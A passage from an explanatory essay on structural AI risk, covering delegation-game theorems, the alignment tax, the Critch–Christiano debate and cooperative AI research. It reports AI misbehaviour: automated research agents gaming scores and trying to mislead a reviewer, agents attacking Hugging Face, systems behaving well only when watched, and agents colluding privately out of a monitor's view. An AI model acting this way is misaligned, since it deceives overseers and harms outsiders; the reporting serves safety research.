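In the version with equal payoffs, both cars have perfect individual alignment and capability. By a simple distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use for illustration, the cars' collective alignment is only 1/3, because each does best with the motorway to itself. If the cars cannot make agreements, their collective capability is 0 and the welfare regret is 4 − 3 = 1.

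A regret of 1 is mild compared with what is possible. According to Lemma 2 of the paper, even when each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal, the principals can lose almost the whole range between the worst payoffs and the ideal ones. This can happen even if the game has only one equilibrium. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that cooperation gives each principal 0.99, mutual defection gives each 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other side gets 0. Two faithful agents would both defect, so each principal would lose 0.98 out of a possible 1.

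Making the agents' preferences more alike doesn't necessarily help. Lemma 4 shows this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, two travellers have lost identical suitcases and each claims between £2 and £100. The airline pays both the lower amount, but adds £2 for whoever claimed less and deducts £2 from the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than £4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. Yet each gains by claiming £1 less than the other, until both claim £2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range.

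### The bound on the principals' loss

Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on welfare regret. In slightly simplified notation, it is

regret ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + c × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first part covers misalignment. For each of the n principals, it multiplies the shortfall in the agent's alignment, 1 − IAᵢ, by mᵢ, the strength of that principal's preferences. The constant K converts distances between preferences into payoffs. This part is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned.

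Inside the square brackets, w₀ is the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium when everyone chooses perfectly, and w_ε is the lowest average they might reach with their actual, imperfect choices. The difference is how much individual incompetence could lower the average payoff. It can be large even if each mistake is small. Lemma 5 describes games that have an ideal equilibrium but where slightly imperfect agents may end up with almost the worst result.

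The other part of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate. The best average payoff the agents could achieve together is w*, so w* − w₀ is what they could gain by cooperating, and 1 − CC is the share of that gain they may miss. The factor c converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

For the two faithful cars, the misalignment term is zero, both cars choose perfectly, c is 1 and R is 0. The formula gives 1 × [0 + (1 − 0)(4 − 3)] = 1, which is the regret we found.

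R covers a problem of fairness. For example, one passenger might be a patient on the way to hospital, whose payoffs are all ten times as large, while her car still counts them on the ordinary scale. The cars cooperate perfectly and split up, but which one gets the motorway makes no difference to them, since their payoffs add up to 8 either way. The passengers' average payoff is (60 + 2)/2 = 31 if the patient gets the motorway and (20 + 6)/2 = 13 if she doesn't. Perfectly aligned and cooperative agents can thus lower their principals' average payoff by 18 because they give the wrong weight to one of them. R disappears if every agent's scale is in the same proportion to its principal's, and it can also be made to disappear if all the agents have identical preferences.

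Even then, conflicts among the principals limit what anyone can achieve. The two passengers both want an empty motorway and would ideally get 6 each, but no outcome gives them more than 4 on average. The paper also bounds this gap using collective alignment.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all of these problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. Solving them all is necessary only to guarantee good outcomes, because the theorem gives an upper bound on the principals' loss. The principals might still do well when that bound is high, for example if misaligned cars choose the best routes by luck.

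The main result for the three answers is that alignment does not logically guarantee good joint outcomes, even when there are no principal-agent failures of any kind. This supports (c) as a matter of logic, but little follows from it about catastrophe, because Lemma 2 measures the loss relative to what is at stake in the game. Losing 98 per cent of the range could mean a war or a slightly longer drive. Getting from the lemma to structural catastrophe requires showing that AI agents will face such a game with human survival at stake and be unable to get out of it.

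### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on random games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games for each setting, each with about ten possible outcomes. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, and low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise good.

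Sourbut and colleagues attribute this result to the ease of coordinating in such small games, so it may not be a reason to fund alignment first. Collective capability also stayed at 0.9 while individual alignment varied, so the simulated agents already had most of the ability to cooperate that real ones might lack. Further runs, with up to about 1,000 outcomes and the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1, showed broadly the same dependence on each measure, although the bound became looser in larger games and at lower settings.

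Random games are also a poor guide to how often faithful agents will harm their principals in practice. If two players each have two options, and each ranks the four outcomes at random, only 1 game in 144 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But real payoffs aren't random. Firms competing for the same customers and states competing for military advantage may face such dilemmas regularly, as the production web assumes.

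One could try to measure the problem in real systems instead. In a test on 100 random games of various sizes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Estimating alignment requires only a sample of outcomes and their value to each party, whereas estimating capability requires comparing outcomes with what the agents could have achieved. Distinguishing individual from collective capability requires observing the agents both alone and together. LaCroix would doubt even the alignment estimates, since he thinks that for complex social goals nobody can write down the true objective against which to measure a system.

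### Whether faithful agents would learn to cooperate

A defender of (a) can accept every lemma and still argue that highly capable, aligned agents would look for a binding agreement to escape a Prisoner's Dilemma, because their principals would want one. Sourbut and colleagues prove that individual and collective capability can occur in any combination, but this follows from their definitions and doesn't rule out the defender's argument. In their definitions, an agent with perfect individual capability makes the best reply to whatever the others do, while negotiating, building trust and enforcing promises count as collective capability. In the real world, individual capability may lead to collective capability, as Carl Shulman assumed when he expected honest AI advisers to help the great powers agree.

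Some economists also expect AI to make agreements easier. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents reduce the effort and expense of finding out what people want, enforcing contracts and verifying identities. Two cars that could easily sign an enforceable contract would toss the coin and keep to the result. This argument concerns markets, where courts already exist. It applies less well to rival states or to firms that antitrust law forbids from making agreements.

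Cooperation is also harder in the model than in much of life because the agents meet only once. Suppose the same two cars meet every morning and take turns on the motorway. If either breaks the arrangement, both take route A from then on. A car that cheats on its beachfront day gets 3 instead of 2, but loses the benefit of taking turns afterwards. If it values each day at a fraction d of the day before, keeping to the arrangement is at least as good as cheating when 2 + 6d ≥ 3 + 3d, that is, when d is at least 1/3, so even a fairly impatient car would cooperate. A one-off decision that can't be reversed, such as launching a first strike or releasing a dangerous system, leaves no later rounds in which cheating could be punished.

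The model also gives each agent a single principal and doesn't let the principals act, so it leaves out voters, shareholders who intervene, and a government that serves all the drivers. Answer (b) therefore remains possible. If a road authority could have persuaded one car to take the beachfront road by charging a toll, a defender of (b) would say that the authority failed the passengers. Within a country, there is often such an agent to blame. Rival states have no common government, so for a catastrophe between them, a defender of (b) would have to find a failure inside one of the states. But a government that gave its citizens the best available response to a dangerous rival may not have failed them.

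## Technical alignment under each answer

Alignment research is useful under all three answers, but researchers should try to produce different things under each. If (a) is right, they mainly need to make aligned systems so cheap that no firm gains by doing without them. If (b) is right, people who delegate work also need tools for inspecting it. If (c) is right, some systems will have to serve several principals at once, and somebody has to check what happens when many aligned systems interact.

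### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is whatever a developer or user gives up, such as money, time or performance, by choosing an aligned system over the best unaligned alternative. In Critch's story about automated firms, the board's regular meetings with its automated chief executive keep the system on course, but they are an alignment tax because they slow the company down.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unaligned system would earn a firm £100 million a year and an aligned one £92 million, so the alignment tax is £8 million. The firm expects misbehaviour by the unaligned system to cost it £5 million a year on average. Outsiders may suffer far more, but the firm doesn't pay for that. The firm is therefore £3 million better off with the unaligned system, and if it chooses the aligned one anyway, a less scrupulous rival can undercut it. If researchers reduce the tax to £4 million,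 the aligned system becomes more profitable and competition favours it.

A fine of £4 million for using unaligned systems would have the same effect, so even a defender of (a) may find that regulation is the cheaper way to get aligned systems into use. The tax doesn't have to be zero, but it has to be lower than the loss that each developer, even the most reckless, expects to bear. Carl Shulman described how a single party that hadn't paid the tax could, as a result, release dangerous systems that beat everyone else's.

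Christiano thinks that preserving human values in a competitive economy will require little sacrifice unless single-single alignment is hard, so he focuses on making alignment easier. Critch expects reaching agreements to be hard too, but he conceded that easier and faster alignment would make the boards in his story less tempted to cut corners.

### Inspection and several principals

Interpretability researchers try to help people understand how AI systems reason and make decisions. In a 2020 post, Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they help to prevent an existential catastrophe. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10, and only accountability research received the same score. He suggested that the most important use of interpretability may be between institutions. Firms and agencies that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, which would make it harder for them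 to cooperate and for anyone to govern them.

Under answer (b), it matters who can use such a tool. If an automated chief executive conceals a loss, software that reveals it to the board protects the shareholders only if the board is honest. If the board wants the loss hidden too, the shareholders need their own access, or an auditor who has it. Alignment researchers can build the tool but can't decide who has the right to use it.

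Serving several principals is a different problem because, as Vanessa Kosoy pointed out, a system with many users must balance their goals and also solve a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when people act strategically. Suppose three farmers share a well that yields 30 units of water a day, and an AI system divides the water in proportion to the need each farmer reports. Each needs 10 units and gets 10 if all are honest. If one claims to need 20, he gets 15 and the other two get 7.5 each, so they have a reason to exaggerate as well. The system is already trying to serve all three farmers, so it needs a better rule rather than more effort.

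Critch rated computational social choice, the field that studies such rules for group decisions, 7 out of 10. He expects companies that can align powerful systems with individual users to sell them widely, and he fears that the resulting society will be too fast and complicated for people to monitor. He would rather build systems that outsiders can recognise as beneficial and fair from the start than make each system ever more faithful to its own user. Christiano replied that a faithful assistant could also help people understand society and influence its direction, which brings part of the problem back to single-single alignment. He added that much of the rest consists of improving laws and institutions, and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

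Answer (c) also affects how researchers should test systems. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A developer that tests its agents only one at a time could miss this. The result doesn't show that perfectly aligned agents would produce misaligned solutions as a team, but the systems on sale aren't perfectly aligned. Single-single alignment can still improve them, so a funder who accepts (c) should still value it. It couldn't help the two faithful cars in the delegation game because they were already perfectly aligned with their passengers.

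### Whether companies will do the work anyway

Critch's case against adding more alignment researchers relies on neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. His 2020 post scores neglect on a scale where 10 is the most neglected, and he calls all of these scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
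|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Learning human preferences is the area closest to single-single alignment. Advertisers need it to predict what people will click on, and technology companies need it to make products that people want. Robust systems are also easier to sell. Critch therefore expects industry to pay for research on both preference learning and robustness, whatever anyone else does.

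Crowding can greatly reduce how much one more researcher adds. If every doubling of a field's workforce brings the same amount of progress, one more researcher in a field of 100 adds about 20 times as much as one more in a field of 2,000. The smaller field would then be the better choice unless a doubling there is worth less than a twentieth of a doubling in the larger one.

Critch did not want Christiano or other established alignment researchers to leave the field. He said companies still need them and that he would not try to convert them unless they were naturally drawn to the other problems. His advice was for newcomers, such as people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He said he would send new researchers to alignment if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

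Christiano answered that the companies in Critch's story do try to align their systems, and fail. He took Critch to mean that they would try so hard that a few more researchers would hardly affect their chances. Critch said this wasn't quite his position. He thinks a newcomer does more good working on problems with many parties because relations between those parties strongly affect what the owners of AI systems want their systems to do. Competition can give an owner a reason to order something destructive, and a perfectly obedient system would carry out the order.

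Unlike the argument from neglect, that second reason doesn't depend on how many people work on alignment. Critch's test for neglect measures the wrong thing, because a company can spend heavily on alignment and still leave important problems unsolved, especially ones its customers don't notice. A chatbot that insults people loses sales at once, but one that behaves well only when observed may sell well for years. The field as a whole can therefore be crowded while few people work on the faults that customers don't notice.

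Rohin Shah's 2021 guess in favour of intent alignment covers only technical research, so it does not compare alignment with governance. He later told Critch that their conversations had persuaded him it isn't very important to settle which of the two is better at the margin.

### Whether better alignment speeds up a race

Critch's more radical claim is that progress on alignment may do harm. In his 2020 post, he argued that such progress brings forward the release of powerful systems and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He assumed that companies release a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability. On that assumption, alignment research lets them release the product sooner but doesn't make it more reliable at release.

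Christiano proposed a different model, in which companies weigh a system's reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and might release the system when the sum of the two is high enough. To compare the models, suppose that reliability and speed both start at 50 points, and that reliability rises by 10 points a year and speed by 20. Extra alignment research raises reliability's growth to 15 points a year.

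| Companies release when | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 80 | After 3 years, with reliability 80 | After 2 years, with reliability 80 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 | After 2 years, with reliability 70 | After about 1.7 years, with reliability about 76 |

The research brings release forward in both models. Society loses a year and gets nothing in return in Critch's model, while in Christiano's it loses about three and a half months and gets a more reliable, somewhat slower system. If something else fixes the release date, such as a law or a shortage of chips, society loses no time and the research only improves the product. Critch agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation.

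Christiano also argued that the claim conflicts with the production web. The firms in that story adopt less reliably aligned systems because these are more capable, and their owners eventually lose all their profits as a result. If reliability were practically the only thing that decides when companies deploy a system, these firms wouldn't adopt such systems. Critch replied that companies aim for only enough reliability to protect their competitive position.

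This reply resolves only part of the conflict. It explains why firms would deploy systems that are unsafe for everyone else, but a fixed threshold doesn't explain why the boards in the story later give up oversight for speed. A threshold that falls as competition increases would explain it, but then companies are weighing reliability against speed, as Christiano said. Critch and Christiano did not take the matter further, partly because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements cover much of what is known about companies' release policies.

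How much the lost time matters depends on the answer. Someone who believes (a) will worry little if systems that really are aligned arrive early, since on that view they would not lead to structural catastrophe. Someone who believes (c) needs the time to develop treaties and institutions, because aligned systems could still contribute to a disaster.

### Techniques that also help misuse

Some alignment techniques could also make AI easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse is very hard without some alignment, because a malicious person can't carry out a long plan with a system that won't reliably follow it. They suspect that three lines of work raise this risk.

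- Learning from feedback trains a system towards answers that people or another AI system rate highly. It makes systems more helpful, including to users with dangerous aims. Developers usually train for harmlessness as well, but a small amount of further training can undo this.
- Representation engineering changes a system's internal activity in order to strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty. The same technique can make a system more deceptive or more inclined to seek power.
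- Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction from outside. People who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

The danger depends on who has access. Anyone who can send messages to a system can try to talk it out of its restrictions. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires access to its inner workings. Usually only the developer has that access, unless it publishes the model. Developers are also a risk, since a government or an ambitious executive could order them to change what the system pursues.

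Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mainly exempt robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This research doesn't determine the system's goals, and it could stop people from persuading the system to ignore its restrictions. But a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect. More tentatively, they also recommend AI control, which aims to prevent damage even from a system that works against its developers.

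The exemption clashes with Critch's ratings. He gave robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, because he expects progress on it mainly to speed up the release of AI products and thinks its researchers seldom reflect on the structure of society. He also thinks it is not very neglected, since companies already have good reason to fund it. The work safest from misuse may therefore not need outside funding. Interpretability has the opposite problem. He rated it highly, but representation engineering builds on methods for reading a system's internal activity, so tools that let a principal inspect an agent under answer (b) could also help someone else manipulate it.

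Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit their case is speculative, and they don't think it justifies giving up on alignment. A funder should still subtract any increase in misuse from the benefit of an alignment grant, even though misuse isn't structural risk. Competition can make that increase larger, because customers pay more for systems that do as they are told, and this gives companies a reason to relax their protections against misuse.

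### Automated alignment research in 2026

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which affects how much another human researcher adds. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of such agents on ten known faults of language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

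A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between a model's original result and a perfect one. Improving a result from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75 per cent, of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, and that mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

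For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning method from the agents was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found that agents that started from a human idea and could revise it did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, a result that avoids this problem. With agents costing roughly $4 an hour and people $150, a lack of human ideas no longer seems to limit this kind of work.

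The methods the agents reported still carried an alignment tax. They made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed the study's check on general ability, but that check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The losses might be partly noise, but a company that sells assistants would care about a loss of that size.

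A monitoring system also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most, an agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance, but eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This suggests that a weaker system can help to align its successor, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

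Other work from 2026 supports this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces faults such as political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses the harder problem of supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

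Yet serious failures continued at the companies with the most money to spend on alignment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, which it suspects is due to changes in training. But it still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behaviour before release.

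Critch can point out that the companies are still trying, so by his own test he has no reason to send newcomers to alignment, while Christiano can point out that they are failing, as the companies in the story did. Both are right about part of the field. Agents can work cheaply on a fault once somebody has built a good test for it, so another person who proposes ways to make small models less sycophantic will add little. But nobody had built the test that would have warned Anthropic, and automated researchers have no score to improve until someone builds one. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults among the main weaknesses of their approach. They add that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and could let capability advance faster than alignment.

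An outside funder who wants to support alignment should therefore look first at work that finds such faults and builds tests for them. Automated repair also makes Critch's worry about early release more pressing. If companies release a system once it passes their tests, they will release it sooner, and it will still have any faults that nobody tests for.

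## Cooperative AI under each answer

If (c) is right, helping AI systems reach and keep agreements addresses a cause of catastrophe that alignment can't remove, since the delegation games showed that even perfectly aligned agents can fail to cooperate. If (b) is right, the work matters because a well-meaning agent that negotiates badly still fails its principal. Under (a), fully aligned systems would not need cooperative AI, but companies already run large groups of agents that are not fully aligned. The main argument against funding it now is that aligned systems could do the research later, and someone who accepts (c) could still fund alignment first for that reason.

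### Bargaining, commitment and norms

Bargaining is a central topic in cooperative AI. Suppose a seller values a machine at £60,000, a buyer values it at £100,000, and each sends an AI negotiator. Any price in between would benefit both, so they have £40,000 to share. A fair negotiator proposes an equal split but will settle for £5,000 if the other side refuses to compromise. A tough one insists on £35,000. Two fair negotiators get £20,000 each for their principals, a tough one facing a fair one gets £35,000, and two tough ones leave without a deal.

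As long as fewer than three quarters of negotiators are tough, a developer can serve its customers better by building another tough one. Once the share reaches three quarters, tough and fair negotiators both earn £8,750 on average, and 56 per cent of negotiations fail. Every negotiator is faithful to its principal, yet the principals get less than half of what they would have got if all the negotiators were fair.

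Researchers who study credible commitment look for promises and threats that the other side has reason to believe. Tools for making such commitments can help with extortion as well as agreement. If a fair negotiator could prove that it would walk away from anything but an equal split, a tough opponent would do better to accept the equal split. But a tough negotiator could use the same technique to prove that it will never accept less than £35,000.

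Communication poses a similar problem. If the buyer's negotiator honestly reveals what the machine is worth to the buyer, the seller may demand £99,000, so researchers look for arrangements in which honesty doesn't cost the honest side money.

Norms save agents from bargaining over everything, provided that somebody notices and punishes violations. Großmann mentions a proposal by Truong and colleagues (2026) to test whether rules, monitoring and sanctions stop groups of agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, and whether a group can recover after a failure.

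One common method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch recommended this field to people concerned about existential risk, because its researchers already study how alliances form and how groups ruin a common resource. He pointed to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with researchers at DeepMind, as one of the few works to connect the two communities.

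### Critch's ratings

A few months earlier, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) had placed multi-agent reinforcement learning far below computational social choice, the study of rules for group decisions. Critch scored each area on its helpfulness, its neglect, and its educational value, meaning how much a researcher worried about existential catastrophe would learn there. He also noted how many people and AI systems are involved in the simplest situation the area applies to.

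| Research area | People | AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | None | One | 1 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (basic theory of agents and decisions) | None | One | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None | Several | 2 | 6 |
| Learning human preferences | One | One | 1 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | One | One | 4 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One | One | 6 | 7 |
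| Interpretability | One | One | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Several | One | 6 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Several | One | 7 | 7 |
| Accountability | Several | Several | 8 | 3 |

The scores for helpfulness rise with the number of people involved much more than with the number of AI systems. They average 2 for the areas without people, 4.75 for those with one person and 7 for those with several. Critch thinks computer scientists can do most for existential safety by preparing for what the public and governments will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. Companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic when the technique for meeting it is ten years away than when it is a year away or already exists.

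Social choice research prepares for the demand that AI should benefit society and remain under its control. Critch expected companies to use multi-agent training, by contrast, mainly to deploy fleets of machines that interact quickly and might endanger people. He also expected it to become popular without outside help, and predicted that its neglect score would fall from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030. He saw more promise in one part of the field, which tries to get separately trained agents to cooperate on competitive tasks. This could prevent conflicts between fleets of AI systems in which bystanders get hurt.

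Critch's later recommendation is compatible with the low score, because he thinks researchers can learn a lot in this field about how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. He explains part of the difficulty in his comments on side effects. When two imperfectly aligned agents interact, each has to keep track of the other, which leaves less capacity to consider outsiders. Courts also find it easier to punish harm when one party is responsible. He therefore highly values work that would help AI systems and their designers reach a common understanding of how to avoid harming third parties. A funder who shares his concerns would look for projects of this kind rather than support multi-agent research in general.

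### Leaving cooperation to aligned AI

In the discussion of the production web, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that once single-single alignment works, people could ask their aligned but uncooperative AI systems to design cooperative ones. Carl Shulman also doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would help much, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the people developing AI.

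As a case for funding alignment first, this argument needs four premises.

1. People will have aligned systems that can design cooperation before AI systems make decisions in which a failure to cooperate would be catastrophic.
2. The systems will find good solutions, and people will be able to recognise them.
3. The parties will adopt these solutions.
4. Cooperation research done before then would add little to what the systems could quickly work out.

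Kosoy gave a reason to expect adoption. An uncooperative system has an incentive to turn itself into a cooperative one if it sees even a small chance that its peers will do the same. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side and mutual defection 1, while a system that cooperates with a defector gets 0. If one system changes itself to cooperate only with others that have made the same change, and 5 per cent of its peers have done so, it can expect 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, compared with 1 if it stays as it is.

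Kosoy's reasoning holds in this case, but only if the system can recognise who has really changed. If a further share f of its peers are impostors that it mistakes for cooperators, its expected payoff falls to 1.1 − f, and changing no longer benefits the system once impostors make up 10 per cent of its peers. AI systems therefore need a way to verify one another's commitments. Aligned systems might invent one, but until they do, they may lack the incentive that is supposed to make them cooperative.

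The premise that people will recognise a good solution is also doubtful. Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. Even if an aligned adviser wouldn't mislead its principal, as a defender of the argument can reply, the buyer's adviser and the seller's adviser may recommend different rules for dividing the £40,000, each favouring its own side. They would then have to bargain over the rule.

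People can agree on such a rule more easily while nobody knows whom it will favour. This may be one reason why some researchers think today's developers are better placed to prevent bargaining failures than the more far-sighted AI systems that will come after them, though these researchers don't think success is guaranteed.

Paul Christiano described a less demanding form of delegation, in which AI systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements, and systems that represent individuals could take part in existing markets and democracies. Critch answered that making each individual more powerful doesn't automatically make society safer and might speed up its destruction. He conceded that an extremely well-aligned system might redesign itself to be transparent and visibly fair if its users needed that, but he didn't want to rely on it doing so.

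Another participant in that discussion asked why anyone would rely only on alignment when work on groups was relatively neglected. The participant suggested that experiments with current agents might reveal a specific way future systems would coordinate harmfully, which a specific regulation could then prevent. Christiano replied that he wasn't proposing to rely only on alignment. He wanted to know why work on groups should be much more important even before accounting for its neglect.

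Automated research makes the last premise more plausible than it was when they wrote. If agents can find remedies for known alignment faults at a few dollars an hour, they may soon do the same for known failures of cooperation. But the agents need a test that produces a score, and a good test of cooperation requires other agents that behave like the ones a system will meet after release. A funder who accepts the deferral argument still has reason to pay for such tests, because later systems will need the tests to do the work that people are leaving to them.

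### An accidental war between loyal systems

The timing premise fails if leaders entrust dangerous decisions to systems that are loyal but not yet good at cooperating. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten to answer any attack with all-out retaliation. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers act on the machines' reports, under public orders to strike back. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and sets off a fast-moving war that kills everyone. More reliable detection would make this less likely, but the malfunction is so deadly only because the countries distrust each other, answer threats with threats and have no way to de-escalate.

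A commenter proposed a variant without a malfunction. The leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are extremely competent. The systems' goals mostly match the leaders', but the systems are bad at bargaining. They commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation, tell their leaders so, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide the systems are still their best chance. The war goes on until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

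If this could happen, it would be a counterexample to (a), at least if "mostly" aligned counts as aligned. It would not establish (c), because principal-agent failures include incompetence, and these systems serve their leaders very badly. The story supports (b), and the remedy would be better bargaining skills and better ways to tell whether a system has them.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expects an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of doing so. Bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but leaders shouldn't be surprised, because the systems would have told them how likely it was.

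The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge their systems correctly. A system that outperforms people in many fields may look trustworthy in one where it isn't, and competition discourages thorough checks. States have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge correctly, successful research on cooperation might be the reason, since it could supply realistic simulations and tools for examining how a system reasons about its rivals.

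Shulman's reply gives reason to think a completely unforeseen war is unlikely, but a forecast prevents a war only if someone acts on it. Suppose a government learns from an accurate AI system that its policy of instant retaliation carries a 2 per cent risk of accidental war each year. The government may accept this risk because it thinks a softer policy would invite an attack. Over 35 years, the chance of at least one accidental war would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. If war came, nobody would have misjudged the system. Great powers would have knowingly taken an enormous risk, which Shulman considered possible though unlikely.

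Forecasts can also change what they predict. Christiano thought that making people's beliefs more accurate might be a better investment than making people more cooperative. Critch agreed, with the reservation that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If each government's system predicts that the other side will strike first, each government has a reason to strike first, which may make the other's prediction come true. Better forecasting would then help only if the two sides also had a way to reassure each other.

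### Whether to start with people

Even if cooperation can't wait for aligned AI, research on AI agents may not be the best way to improve it. Christiano thinks that reasonably aligned AI systems will face coordination problems very similar to those among people. He therefore thinks that helping existing people and institutions coordinate is generally more valuable than working on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. He also says that one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment is making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction.

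Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work can improve coordination between people. His example was the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement once its conditions are met. He said this technical idea had already changed how some people cooperate, though he did not claim it would save the world.

Smart contracts work best when a computer can both check the condition and control what is at stake, as with a payment in digital currency. Two AI companies that agreed to delay a release could use one to take a deposit from either company if it broke its word. But the program couldn't detect by itself whether a company was secretly training a new system, so the companies would need inspectors or monitoring equipment whose reports they both trusted. For the agreements that matter most to structural risk, Christiano's advice to start with people and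 institutions is therefore sound, and technical researchers can contribute most by making promises easier to verify.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Several experiments from 2026 show that a group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone. Großmann describes one by Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of several agents. The underlying models had all been trained to follow the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's written statement of principles for its models. The organisations' solutions achieved business goals better than those of single agents but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

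This combination is worrying because a firm that looks only at business results would choose the organisation. The remedy depends on the cause. Agents that pursue a goal more effectively might cut more corners even when they work alone. The case for a separate group effect would be strongest if single agents with business results as good as the organisation's had higher ethical scores.

De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among agents. They called an agent aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite position. For example, ten agents might answer a question in turn. Left to themselves, seven would choose A and three would choose B, but each joins whichever side is ahead by at least two. If the first two to answer prefer B, the other eight also choose B, but if the first two prefer A, all ten choose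 A. Bajaj and colleagues likewise found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision, even with the same models and instructions.

Following one's default is a much weaker condition than intent alignment. An agent that changes its mind after hearing from better-informed colleagues may be serving its principal well. The finding is more troubling when the default is a safety rule, because a few agents that ignore the rule could lead many others to ignore it too.

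Nakamura and colleagues gave their agents a shared, cooperative objective and let them communicate privately. Although nobody told the agents to collude, private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, and the group then performed worse. But agents that discussed colluding didn't always do it. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore raise some false alarms, and one that only watches actions would miss the chance to intervene early.

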